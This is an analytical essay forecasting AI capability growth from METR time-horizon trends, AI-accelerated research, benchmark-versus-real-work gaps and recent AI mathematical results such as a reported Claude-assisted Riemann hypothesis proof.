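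Even so, the public frontier doesn't show a doubling. Epoch AI's index has kept rising by 14 to 16 points a year, and a doubling would have brought the rate to about 28. Differences between the tests may explain part of the gap. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks (ones where a model works through many steps on its own), while progress in mathematics has more influence on the upper end of Epoch AI's. He would watch Anthropic's index more closely because coding matters more to research feedback.

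That is sensible for someone trying to detect the feedback early, but it is a reason for caution when betting on general progress, because AI research may be speeding up most on the tasks that are easiest to grade. METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks. But scores can also miss real progress. METR notes that AI's mathematics scores have not started rising much faster, even as models solve problems that mathematicians had been stuck on for decades.

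Spending is another possible cause. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* computation, but Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee in a personal capacity, points out that Anthropic also runs finished models to write software, design experiments and generate training data. Every leading developer has greatly increased the computation it uses for these tasks. Anthropic's total computing costs rose almost fourfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

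This is consistent with METR's claim that AI is doing more of the research. But it means Anthropic is paying for the extra speed, so the speed could stop rising when the spending does. In the formula, some of what looks like a high $s$ would be growth in the other inputs.

*Iron Makes Iron* calls this weak recursion, in which a technology helps people make more and better versions of itself, as iron tools helped smiths make iron. In strong recursion, a technology would plan and develop its successor by itself. The essay finds ample evidence of weak recursion and almost none of strong recursion. METR's findings agree so far, since Anthropic's staff told it that AI mostly assists them. But the formula doesn't require strong recursion. If AI assistance improved fast enough, progress could keep accelerating with people still choosing the goals.

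A trend can also speed up for reasons unrelated to feedback. Epoch AI, for example, attributes the earlier acceleration in public scores to the arrival of reasoning models.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed an economic model of self-sustaining acceleration for METR in July 2026. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that the feedback would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. If strength means the ratio $r$, his estimate implies that $r$ is now between 0.1 and 0.2 and that AI's help would make progress only 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast in the long run.

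METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic suggests a higher figure. METR estimates a speed-up of 1.9, and if AI contributes 80% of it, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Treating 1.72 as the settled effect of AI's help gives $r = 0.42$. By the same method, Ord's estimate of 1.4 gives about 0.24, and a threefold speed-up, the highest that METR said wouldn't surprise it, gives about 0.62. All are below 1, so no figure in METR's range implies runaway growth.

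The calculation is rough because it assumes that the pace has settled, and METR says it may still be rising. The value of $r$ could also change as AI takes over more of the work. Suppose AI still does its share 12 times as fast as people, but the share grows from 55% to 90%. Overall research speed would then rise from 2 to 5.7 times its old level. The last human tasks therefore matter a great deal, and they may be the hardest to automate. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* suggests that it may be some time before an AI can negotiate for a collection of undigitised scientific papers. But it notes that designing new algorithms seemed one of the safer jobs until a Google DeepMind model began doing it.

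Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but that they see signs it soon could. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies the risks of automated AI research, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and now says he was seriously wrong.

### The growth assumption in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, the 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, used a forecast in which time horizons might grow faster than exponentially even before AI began speeding up research. In that version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, as in the top row of the table above. If the first doubling takes a time $d$, the first $N$ doublings take

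$$d\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{N-1}) = 10\,d\,(1-0.9^N)$$

However many doublings you need, they never take more than $10d$.

One argument for this shape, which Todd reports, is that long tasks draw on the same general skills. An AI that can plan and correct its mistakes well enough to finish a weeks-long project should need to learn little more to finish a months-long one. The people in METR's studies are a rough precedent, since competent professionals don't need new abilities each time a project's length doubles.

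*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by the blogger titotal, criticized the assumption. On such a curve, the forecast date barely depends on how good AI is today. For example, with a first doubling of 110 days, a model with a 16-hour horizon reaches 2,000 hours (about a working year) in 572 days. A model with a one-minute horizon, almost a thousand times shorter, takes 914 days, less than a year longer. Under ordinary exponential growth, the gap would be three years. titotal also argued that neither METR's data nor the arguments in the forecast justified choosing this curve.

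Eli Lifland, one of the forecast's authors, accepted some of the criticisms but defended its general shape. An AI that could do everything people can do, however long it takes them, would have an infinite time horizon. An exponential never reaches infinity, so the horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially at some point for such an AI to arrive.

Lifland's argument is sound, but it doesn't show that the bend has begun or that 10% is the right figure. titotal is right that too much depends on the assumption. The curve was also well above the measured horizons in 2025. But *AI 2027* was too slow in predicting when research would reach double speed. It didn't expect this until early 2027, a few months later than METR's estimate for Anthropic. The forecast treats the shape of the horizon trend and the speed-up of research as separate assumptions, so the accuracy of one is little evidence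 about the other.

### Putting feedback into the forecast

METR's latest doubling time of about 110 days already reflects the help that AI gave researchers before November 2026. A forecaster who halves it to 55 days because Anthropic's research has doubled in speed would count much of that help twice. For a one-year bet, 110 days is still a sensible central estimate.

For a three-year bet, the upper end of the range needs to be higher. If the pace rose by half after the first year and stayed there, the horizon would grow about 10,000-fold in three years instead of 1,000-fold. That would take only a moderate further speed-up at the frontier, with no runaway acceleration.

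Feedback could also offset a shortage of computing power. If growth in training computation fell from fourfold to 1.5-fold a year while methods kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would grow only 4.5-fold a year. But if AI doubled the pace of that improvement, fitting two years of progress into one, methods would improve ninefold a year and effective compute would grow 13.5-fold, slightly faster than now. The real offset would probably be smaller, because researchers need computers to test their ideas. A forecaster who expects chips to run short in 2029 should therefore expect some slowing, but less than the shortage alone would cause.

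## Checking the benchmark trend against real work

METR designed its tasks so that it could score them, and models could keep improving at them while improving much less at people's actual jobs. The best check is to look at work that people gave to AI because they wanted it done. OpenAI and Google have both published AI agents' success rates on tasks from their own researchers.

### Naam's case

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues from these figures that METR's chart and the forecasts based on it are badly misleading about real work. He finds that AI can handle research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate. Forecasters often estimate a model's 80% time horizon from its ECI score, using the rule of thumb that five more points double the horizon. Their estimates are 41 times Naam's figure for Google and 33 times his figure for OpenAI,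 or roughly six and nine hours.

The 16 minutes is Naam's own adjusted figure. Agents sometimes fail because a researcher asked for something ambiguous or impossible, or because a tool broke. Naam allowed for such cases, so his estimate of OpenAI's horizon is longer than the published success rates imply.

If the gap stayed the same size, it would only delay progress on real work. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest pace. Naam accepts that exponential growth would soon make up a fixed gap, so his more important claim is that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. Google has published figures for only one period, so the evidence for a widening gap comes entirely from OpenAI.

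### Why real tasks have shorter horizons

OpenAI and METR both acknowledge a gap between benchmark tasks and real work. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI finds its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on the easier, more verifiable ones in METR's original suite. Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. A computer can score all of them, none involves working with or against other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few carry heavy penalties for mistakes.

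Horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but those for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly. METR estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A 33-fold gap between benchmarks and real research is therefore not unusual.

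Part of the gap depends on whose working time you count. In Kwa and colleagues' comparison, newcomers like those METR pays took 5 to 18 times longer than the code's maintainers. If OpenAI's and Google's estimates are for researchers who know their own systems, this difference could account for much of the gap. Naam considers this explanation but puts the effect at up to tenfold, too small to explain factors of 33 and 41.

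However, those factors compare real work with horizons estimated from ECI scores, not with horizons METR measured. With 80,000 Hours' figure of three hours for the measured 80% horizon, the gap is 11-fold for OpenAI and 20-fold for Google, which is close to what unfamiliarity with the code could produce. If Moss is right that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too high, the three hours become 18 minutes, almost the same as Naam's figure for OpenAI. Unfamiliarity and Moss's correction can't both apply in full, because together they would more than explain the gap. But they show that a large gap at 80% can arise without models failing at real work in some new way.

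### OpenAI's success rates

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, makes progress look much faster than Naam does. It estimates how often agents completed research tasks on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success doubled on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones in seven months. We can turn these rates into time horizons with METR's formula, in which the odds of success on a task of length $t$ are $(h/t)^\beta$, where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ is the slope. Take the geometric middle of each range as its typical length, so that $t_1$ is 170 minutes and $t_2$ is 339. If the odds at those lengths are $o_1$ and $o_2$, then

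$$\beta = \frac{\ln(o_1/o_2)}{\ln(t_2/t_1)}, \qquad h = t_1\, o_1^{1/\beta}$$

In March the odds halved from 0.299 to 0.149 when the task length doubled, so $\beta$ is almost exactly 1. The 50% horizon $h$ is then $170 \times 0.299$, or about 51 minutes, and the 80% horizon is $h\,(1/4)^{1/\beta}$, or about 13 minutes. In October the odds were 0.852 and 0.538, which gives a $\beta$ of 0.66, a 50% horizon of 133 minutes and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

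The 50% horizon therefore doubled in about five months, while the 80% horizon grew by only 30%. The slope fell because agents gained more on long tasks than on short ones. So OpenAI's claim that its agents are improving fast is consistent with Naam's claim that the tasks they do reliably have hardly become longer.

This is only arithmetic from two data points for each month. It assumes that the success rate falls along a logistic curve as tasks get longer, that the same curve continues far below two hours, and that the mix of tasks and OpenAI's way of judging them didn't change between March and October. The result of 16 minutes matches Naam's figure partly by coincidence, because he adjusted for impossible tasks and this calculation doesn't.

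### Is the gap really widening?

The 50% horizons are close to the lengths of the tasks OpenAI measured, especially in October. The 80% horizons are about a tenth as long as the typical task in the shorter range, so a small error in the slope changes them a lot. The slopes also seem wrong, because the March and October curves cross at about eight minutes. That would mean October's agents were worse than March's at anything shorter, which is hard to believe.

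METR found that giving every model the same slope predicted results best on its own tasks. If we do that here, using the average of the two slopes (0.83), the picture changes:

| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, separate slopes | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon, separate slopes | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 50% horizon, shared slope | 37 minutes | 150 minutes | 3.5 months |
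| 80% horizon, shared slope | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 3.5 months |

With a shared slope, both horizons grow fourfold in seven months, almost exactly METR's latest pace, and the gap between them stays constant. The implied success rates are 22% and 14% in March and 47% and 34% in October. Each is within 1.5 percentage points of OpenAI's figure, a small error for estimates of this kind. The four published rates therefore fit a constant gap about as well as a widening one.

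Naam worked from a monthly series, so his evidence of slow growth at 80% may be better than these four numbers. But horizons this short fall between 2 and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found METR's tasks about equally hard for AI. If the same is true of real research, 9, 16 and 28 minutes all represent nearly the same ability. A slightly better model could jump from one end of that range to the other, and a somewhat worse one could drop to a minute or two.

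Tasks that fail for reasons other than length also affect the 80% horizon much more than the 50% one. The model in the earlier example had a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. If 15% of the tasks people give it are impossible, whatever their length, its 50% horizon falls to 79 minutes and its 80% horizon to five minutes. If 20% are impossible, it has no 80% horizon, however capable it is. Naam was therefore right to adjust OpenAI's figures, but this sensitivity also makes his result depend heavily on the size of the adjustment.

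New data could settle the question fairly soon. By February 2027, the 80% horizon will reach about 19 minutes if the trends with separate slopes continue, or about an hour if the trends with a shared slope do. Success rates on tasks of 10 to 60 minutes would be more useful than either curve, because they would measure the 80% horizon directly.

### How OpenAI judges success

OpenAI's figures also have weaknesses. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's September report with the same main title, says that an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded and that OpenAI left out uncertain outcomes. If these are more common in work that is hard to check, leaving them out makes the agents' record look more like a benchmark than it should. OpenAI updated its method in November, so the two reports' success rates aren't directly comparable.

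The September report also found that people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November rates are for tasks that agents completed on their own, so they better measure what you can delegate without supervision.

OpenAI acknowledges that researchers may also have changed what they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). If researchers learned which jobs suit agents, success rates would rise without any improvement in the models. If they gave harder jobs of the same length to better agents, the rates would understate the improvement. Without a fixed set of tasks, nobody can tell which effect was larger.

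METR's method has nearly the opposite problem. The tasks stay fixed, but METR explains in its January note that it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet and may be able to do in one or two years. Progress on these tasks could easily be faster than progress on work in general, which wasn't selected for being almost within reach.

### What an unreliable agent is worth

Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is too low to show that a model is reliable. This is a good objection to reading METR's chart as a list of jobs that AI can take over. But an agent that fails half the time can still be very useful if its failures are easy to spot.

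Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, an agent succeeds 46% of the time, and checking its work takes 20 minutes. Delegating saves 83 minutes on average but adds 20 minutes of checking, so the researcher gains about an hour. If checking took 83 minutes, the researcher would gain nothing. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes people need a lot of effort to correct. An agent's value therefore depends on how long its work takes to check as much as on its horizon.

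OpenAI's researchers seem to value the agents. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 of agent work a day at OpenAI's customer prices, up 62% from September. When OpenAI asked what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model.

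These people work for the company that makes the agents and don't pay for them, so their answers probably overstate the value. Even so, their answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that agents are useful only for 16-minute jobs. The 80% horizon alone is therefore not enough to estimate how much AI speeds up research.

### Which kinds of work go well

Success rates vary widely between kinds of research work at OpenAI. The rates below for answering technical questions and building training environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. The rates for the three broader categories come from TechRadar and cover August to October.

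| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run finished models | 25% |

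Agents do best at communication and worst at writing code, the reverse of what we'd expect if only ease of checking mattered. They fail three times in four at writing code that runs finished models, even though it's easy to check whether such code works. These tasks may be longer, or an AI classifier may grade written summaries more leniently than programs. But the table is evidence against a simple division between checkable work that AI can do and other work that it can't.

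The mixture also helps explain the low 80% horizon. When agents nearly always succeed at some kinds of work and usually fail at others, the overall success rate falls slowly with task length, because success also depends on the kind of task. An average over all of OpenAI's research therefore doesn't describe any particular job very well. A forecaster who cares about one kind of work should look for the trend in that kind of work.

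### METR's judgment tasks

OpenAI's figures cover work that someone could mark as done or not done. In their November update, Kinniment and colleagues also tested models on work whose quality experts have to judge. METR chose tasks relevant to automating AI research.

In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. The test is realistic because designing evaluations is METR's own job, and there is no answer key. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, but that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

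Those two results seem to conflict. The most likely explanation is that METR's bar is lower than actual usefulness, so a design can be respectable without being one METR would want to run. If so, models improved noticeably in a year but still produced nothing of practical value. Quoting only one of the results is misleading.

In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had used similar material before in its tests of Claude Opus 5.5, which METR (2026) summarised in September. Those tests included conceptual arguments that people had already rated. Comparing a model's ratings with experts' ratings measures part of judgment, but only as agreement with those experts, who may disagree with each other or be wrong.

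Neither task gives a growth rate. Two verbal grades a year apart can't show whether improvement is exponential, and there is no unit for measuring the change from "clearly below" to "borderline above". Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. So the evidence supports the claim that models' judgment is behind their coding, but not that their judgment has stopped improving or will improve more slowly from now on.

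### Why training may not carry over

Much of the recent growth in time horizons came from reinforcement learning, which works best when a developer can check answers quickly, cheaply and accurately. A single computer can run a one-minute software test about half a million times a year. If a choice of research direction takes six months to prove right or wrong, the developer gets only two results a year, and luck or a competitor's work may have decided the outcome.

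Developers can have another model grade the work instead, but a poor grader rewards a lot of bad work. Suppose 5% of a model's research proposals are good, and the grader passes 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Then only 19% of the rewarded proposals are good. If the grader passed just 1% of the bad ones, as a careful set of software tests might, the share would be 83%. Models are weak at scoring arguments, which makes them poor graders, so this weakness matters for training as well as for use.

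According to Infobae, METR similarly warns in its study of Anthropic that the company's index covers easily verified tasks and could exaggerate the real improvement.

There are also reasons to expect some of this progress to carry over. Planning, noticing mistakes and keeping track of a long project are useful whether or not anyone can check the final result. Better coding agents also let researchers try more ideas, which partly makes up for weak judgment about which ones to try. METR's evaluation designers improved too, even though a language model can't simply run a test to learn whether an evaluation is worth using.

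OpenAI's staff describe a small change of this kind between two models released in 2026. Researchers who worked on pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) credited people with all the central ideas for GPT-6 Astra. Infobae reports that for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, the pretraining researchers developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

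These are a few people's recollections, and it is hard to tell after a long conversation whose idea something was. Some of their colleagues complain that agents lack "research taste" and produce sloppy work that needs close review. Still, these reports concern the ability that sceptics most doubt, and they come from researchers who had said the opposite about a model released two months earlier.

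### What would show that it does

A convincing test would give successive models the same hard-to-check tasks and have experts grade the results alongside work by people of known experience, without knowing which came from a model. If models went from matching a new graduate to matching a researcher with five years' experience while their coding horizons grew tenfold, that would be good evidence that gains in coding carry over to hard-to-check work. If their grades stayed level instead, the sceptics would have a strong case.

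Companies could run a better version of OpenAI's measurement too. Researchers would write down each task before the company randomly assigned it to an agent or a person, so people couldn't give agents only the tasks that suit them. Measuring the total time spent, including checking and repairs, would show how much work the agents saved.

A forecaster shouldn't treat METR's hours as hours of real work. The evidence supports a large gap between the two, probably between 10-fold and 40-fold at 80% success, but doesn't show whether the gap is growing. At 50% success, OpenAI's agents have improved at worst moderately more slowly than METR's trend, with a doubling time of about five months instead of 3.6. For work that depends mainly on judgment, there isn't yet a trend to extrapolate.

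## Estimating when AI could pass the frontier of human knowledge

A forecaster turns a trend into a date by choosing a target, counting the doublings still needed and multiplying by the doubling time. If the time horizon is now $h_0$, the target is $H$ and the doubling time is $d$, the wait is

$$T = d\,\log_2\frac{H}{h_0}$$

It is easy to calculate when the trend reaches a given value of $H$, but no value obviously means "past the frontier of human knowledge", because METR uses only tasks that people can do. Getting from dates for long tasks to a date for new knowledge takes further argument.

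### From a time horizon to a date

Two common targets are a work-month (167 hours) and a work-year (2,000 hours). METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in March 2026. From 16 hours, a work-month is 3.4 doublings away and a work-year is 7. Those doublings would take about 12 and 25 months at METR's latest pace of 3.6 months per doubling, or 24 and 49 months at the pre-2024 pace of seven months.

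METR's November update provides a newer starting point, the time horizon of one working week that Faisal reports for September's GPT-6 Astra. If a working week means 40 hours, a horizon of one work-month is 2.1 doublings away and one work-year is 5.6 doublings away.

| Starting point | Doubling time | Work-month | Work-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, March 2026 | 3.6 months | March 2027 | April 2028 |
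| 16 hours, March 2026 | 7 months | March 2028 | April 2030 |
| 40 hours, September 2026 | 3.6 months | April 2027 | May 2028 |
| 40 hours, September 2026 | 7 months | November 2027 | December 2029 |

The newer starting point hardly changes the fast dates, because the horizon grew at close to the fast pace between the two starting points. It makes the slow dates about four months earlier.

If growth stopped after one more year, in September 2027, the horizon would stay at about 400 hours (ten working weeks) at the fast pace or 130 hours at the slow one. Neither would reach a work-year, and only the fast pace would reach a work-month. Even that result depends on the starting point. A forecaster who started from 16 hours in March 2026 and allowed one year of fast growth would get 161 hours, just short of a work-month.

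When METR first published its trend in March 2025, it calculated that models would reach a work-month between late 2028 and early 2031, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025). Every work-month date in the table is earlier than that range because horizons have since grown faster than the original trend.

An error in the starting value has a fairly small effect. If Astra's true horizon were 20 hours, each date would be one doubling later, or 3.6 months at the fast pace. An error in the doubling time matters more the further away the target is. Adding one month to it delays the work-month by two months and the work-year by nearly six. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% makes the horizon four to six times shorter, which delays each date by seven to nine months at the fast pace.

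Correcting for real work changes the table's dates the most. OpenAI's published success rates imply that its agents had a 50% horizon of 133 to 150 minutes on its own research tasks in October 2026, doubling every 3.5 to five months. If that growth continued, the agents would reach a work-month between July 2028 and May 2029, and a work-year between August 2029 and November 2030. For research, these dates are better than the table's, but they rest on success rates from only two months.

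### Long tasks and new knowledge

Every task on METR's scale has at least a rough human working time, but an unsolved problem has none. The years people have already spent on it without success give only a lower limit. Solving it could take one more year or a thousand, or humans might never manage it.

A task can also be long without leading to anything new. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) mentions an AI system that translated Bun, a 500,000-line program, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. That would take a person a very long time, but programmers already know how to do it.

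New results can also come from many short steps. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has a language model write many candidate solutions as code, then keeps the best tenth and builds on them. It repeats this for tens of thousands of rounds. Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025) reports that researchers including the mathematician Terence Tao tried it on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer on most and improved on it for some.

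So a model with a work-year horizon might discover nothing, even if a model with a much shorter one discovers a lot. In 2025, Second Thoughts made a similar point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace most workers. It argued that METR's study gave little evidence about when AGI would arrive, apart from some evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

A forecaster can estimate when AI will routinely add to human knowledge by assuming that AI research resembles human research. Most scientists find something new, if usually minor, in a year of full-time work. An AI that could do half the research projects that take a scientist a year should therefore routinely produce new results. On this assumption, the dates from OpenAI's own research tasks suggest that AI will do so in fields like AI research around 2030. But those tasks are short pieces of projects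 that people planned. Choosing a question worth a year's work is a different skill, and METR's judgment tasks suggest that models are weaker at it.

### Does learning from people set a ceiling?

Some argue that AI will never pass the frontier of human knowledge with present methods, because language models learn by predicting what people wrote. On this view, a perfect predictor would write like the people it learned from, mistakes included, and could never know more than they did.

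Even a model that only imitates human work could pass the frontier of human knowledge, because it reads far more than any one person. If two specialists who never meet each publish half of a solution, a model trained on both papers could combine the halves without having a new idea. Some of AI's recent mathematical results look like combinations of this kind.

The better reply is that developers no longer train models only to imitate, since reinforcement learning rewards whichever of a model's own attempts pass an automatic check. Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of solving a problem on any one attempt. After $N$ independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

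$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If each attempt has a probability $p$ of one in 10,000 of solving a problem, 30,000 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. The checker picks out the success, training on it raises $p$, and harder problems that were once hopeless now have a small chance of being solved. This loop can work on problems no person has ever solved, as long as people supply a reliable way of checking answers.

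The best-known precedent is AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. AlphaGo, an earlier program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, had learned partly from records of human games. AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned from the results of games against itself. It beat the strongest existing programs at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), so doing without human examples helped, at least in games.

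Games are an unusually easy case, though, because every game ends with a result that even a beginner can learn from, and an opponent of the right strength is always available. An open problem in mathematics gives no signal until someone solves it, so if $p$ is zero, no number of attempts will help.

AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, partly solved this. Dong-A Ilbo reports that it trained by AlphaZero-style reinforcement learning on about 80 million mathematical statements written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Given a hard problem, it first generates and trains on millions of similar ones, which provide the intermediate successes that the hard problem doesn't. It solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five of the 609 contestants had solved.

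Human data therefore doesn't set a ceiling where answers can be checked and a model can find easier problems on the way to hard ones. It is more likely to set one where people's opinions are the only check, since training then rewards whatever those people already think is good. Sciences such as biology fall between these cases because experiments provide a reliable check but can take months. Genewein and colleagues think AI may get past a shortage of human data relatively smoothly by training on data it generates itself, in simulations and in the real world. So far the evidence for that is much better in mathematics than in any other field.

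### The Riemann hypothesis

The strongest evidence came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians considered the most important open problem in their field. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It states that a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers equals zero only at the negative even integers and at numbers with real part 1/2.

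Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it the next day. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they ran several independent proof checkers, including two that have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect argument.

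A checker confirms that a proof is valid, but someone also has to confirm that it proves the right statement. *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, raised this issue before the certification and put the chance that the proof was correct at 98 to 99%. Two tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, so the proof is unusually well verified for a scientific claim.

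It is less certain how much of the credit belongs to AI. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* relays Alpöge's account of about six weeks of joint work, in which he steered the search towards certain avenues and Claude proposed and developed the arguments. Claude's role grew, and by the end it was making advances that he couldn't fully follow. People also built Lean and Mathlib, without which nobody could have trusted the result so quickly. The expert and the model passed the frontier together, and nobody has shown that Claude would have found the proof without his direction.

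No human yet fully understands the proof, but for a forecast of what AI can do, a correct proof counts whether or not people understand it. One can reasonably doubt that it has added to human *knowledge* yet, and Brian Conrad, another mathematician, criticised Alpöge for releasing a proof he didn't fully understand.

A rival proof offers a rare chance to compare AI with METR's scale. On the same day, Alessandro Masullo, a former doctoral student of Conrad's, released an incomplete draft after working on it for nearly 12 years without AI. Conrad considers it credible, but mathematicians are still checking it. If it holds up and Masullo worked on it full time, the Riemann hypothesis would be a task of about 24,000 hours. The 50% horizon would reach that length in mid-2029 if it started from Astra's 40 hours and doubled every 3.6 months.

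The proof with Claude came about two and a half years sooner. One success with expert guidance isn't a 50% success rate, so the proof doesn't refute the trend, but it shows that the trend can badly mislead anyone trying to predict when a first success in mathematics will come. Forecasters who relied on mathematicians' expectations did no better. In October, OpenAI had announced that a model had solved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, an important stepping stone. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times in *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* that he had never expected to see even that in his lifetime.

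### Other results, from better to worse checked

The Indian Express article *AI solved an 80-year maths problem. Here’s why this matters beyond mathematics* reports that nine mathematicians verified OpenAI's solution to the planar unit distance problem. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how to place points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are the same distance apart, and most mathematicians believed that something close to a square grid was best. In May 2026 an OpenAI model drew on several fields of mathematics to find a family of arrangements that does better. Thomas Bloom, one of the nine who verified the result, keeps a public list of Erdős's problems and had expected a solution to be a long way off.

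Earlier, in October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten Erdős problems, then deleted the post after Bloom pointed out that the model had only found solutions already in the literature. A proof checker can verify that a solution is correct but not that it is new, so claims about the frontier also need checking by someone who knows the literature.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, all from a model it hadn't released. Many include Lean proofs, which are about as safe as the Riemann proof if they state the right theorems. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the others could contain errors. People had posed most of these problems and built the theory around them, and they now have to work out which results matter. We also can't calculate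 a success rate without knowing how many problems the model attempted. Epoch AI's fixed list of 50 unsolved problems is smaller but better for calculating one.

Credit for a discovery can be hard to divide between AI and humans. OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to reach a proposed solution to a famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) stresses the earlier human research and the controversy over what counts as an AI discovery. The 88 hours therefore cover only the last part of a much longer effort. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result.

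Rodriguez mentions another problem, open for 87 years, that AI helped to settle. She doesn't name it or say what humans contributed, so it adds little to the cases above.

The best-known and most disputed claim outside mathematics is Anthropic's statement in September 2026 that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. According to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) in The New York Times, a group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If that is right, the discovery may be real, but people had made much of it before the model was involved, so it is poor evidence that AI has passed the frontier in biology.

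### Has AI already passed the frontier?

The date depends on the milestone. AI has solved problems that no human had solved, and in mathematics it now does so routinely. The Hindustan Times counts hundreds of long-standing mathematics problems that AI has solved since September. Autumn 2026 is a reasonable estimate for when AI would routinely pass the frontier in mathematics, provided an expert may guide it.

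Other fields may not follow soon. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) observed in August that AI's greatest mathematical successes had come from Erdős's problems, and that mathematicians were studying what makes those problems unusual. The Riemann proof makes it less likely that AI can solve only one style of problem, but every success so far has been on a problem with a clear statement and a checkable answer. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the intelligence needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

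Benchmarks suggest that AI's abilities differ modestly even between mathematics and software engineering. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee reports that Astra scored a record 170 on a version of the ECI built from mathematics tests, but 164 on the software version, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. If points mean the same on both versions, Astra's six-point gap equals about five months of progress at the recent rate. AI is much further behind on work that depends on judgment, as METR's judgment tasks showed in the same month that Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

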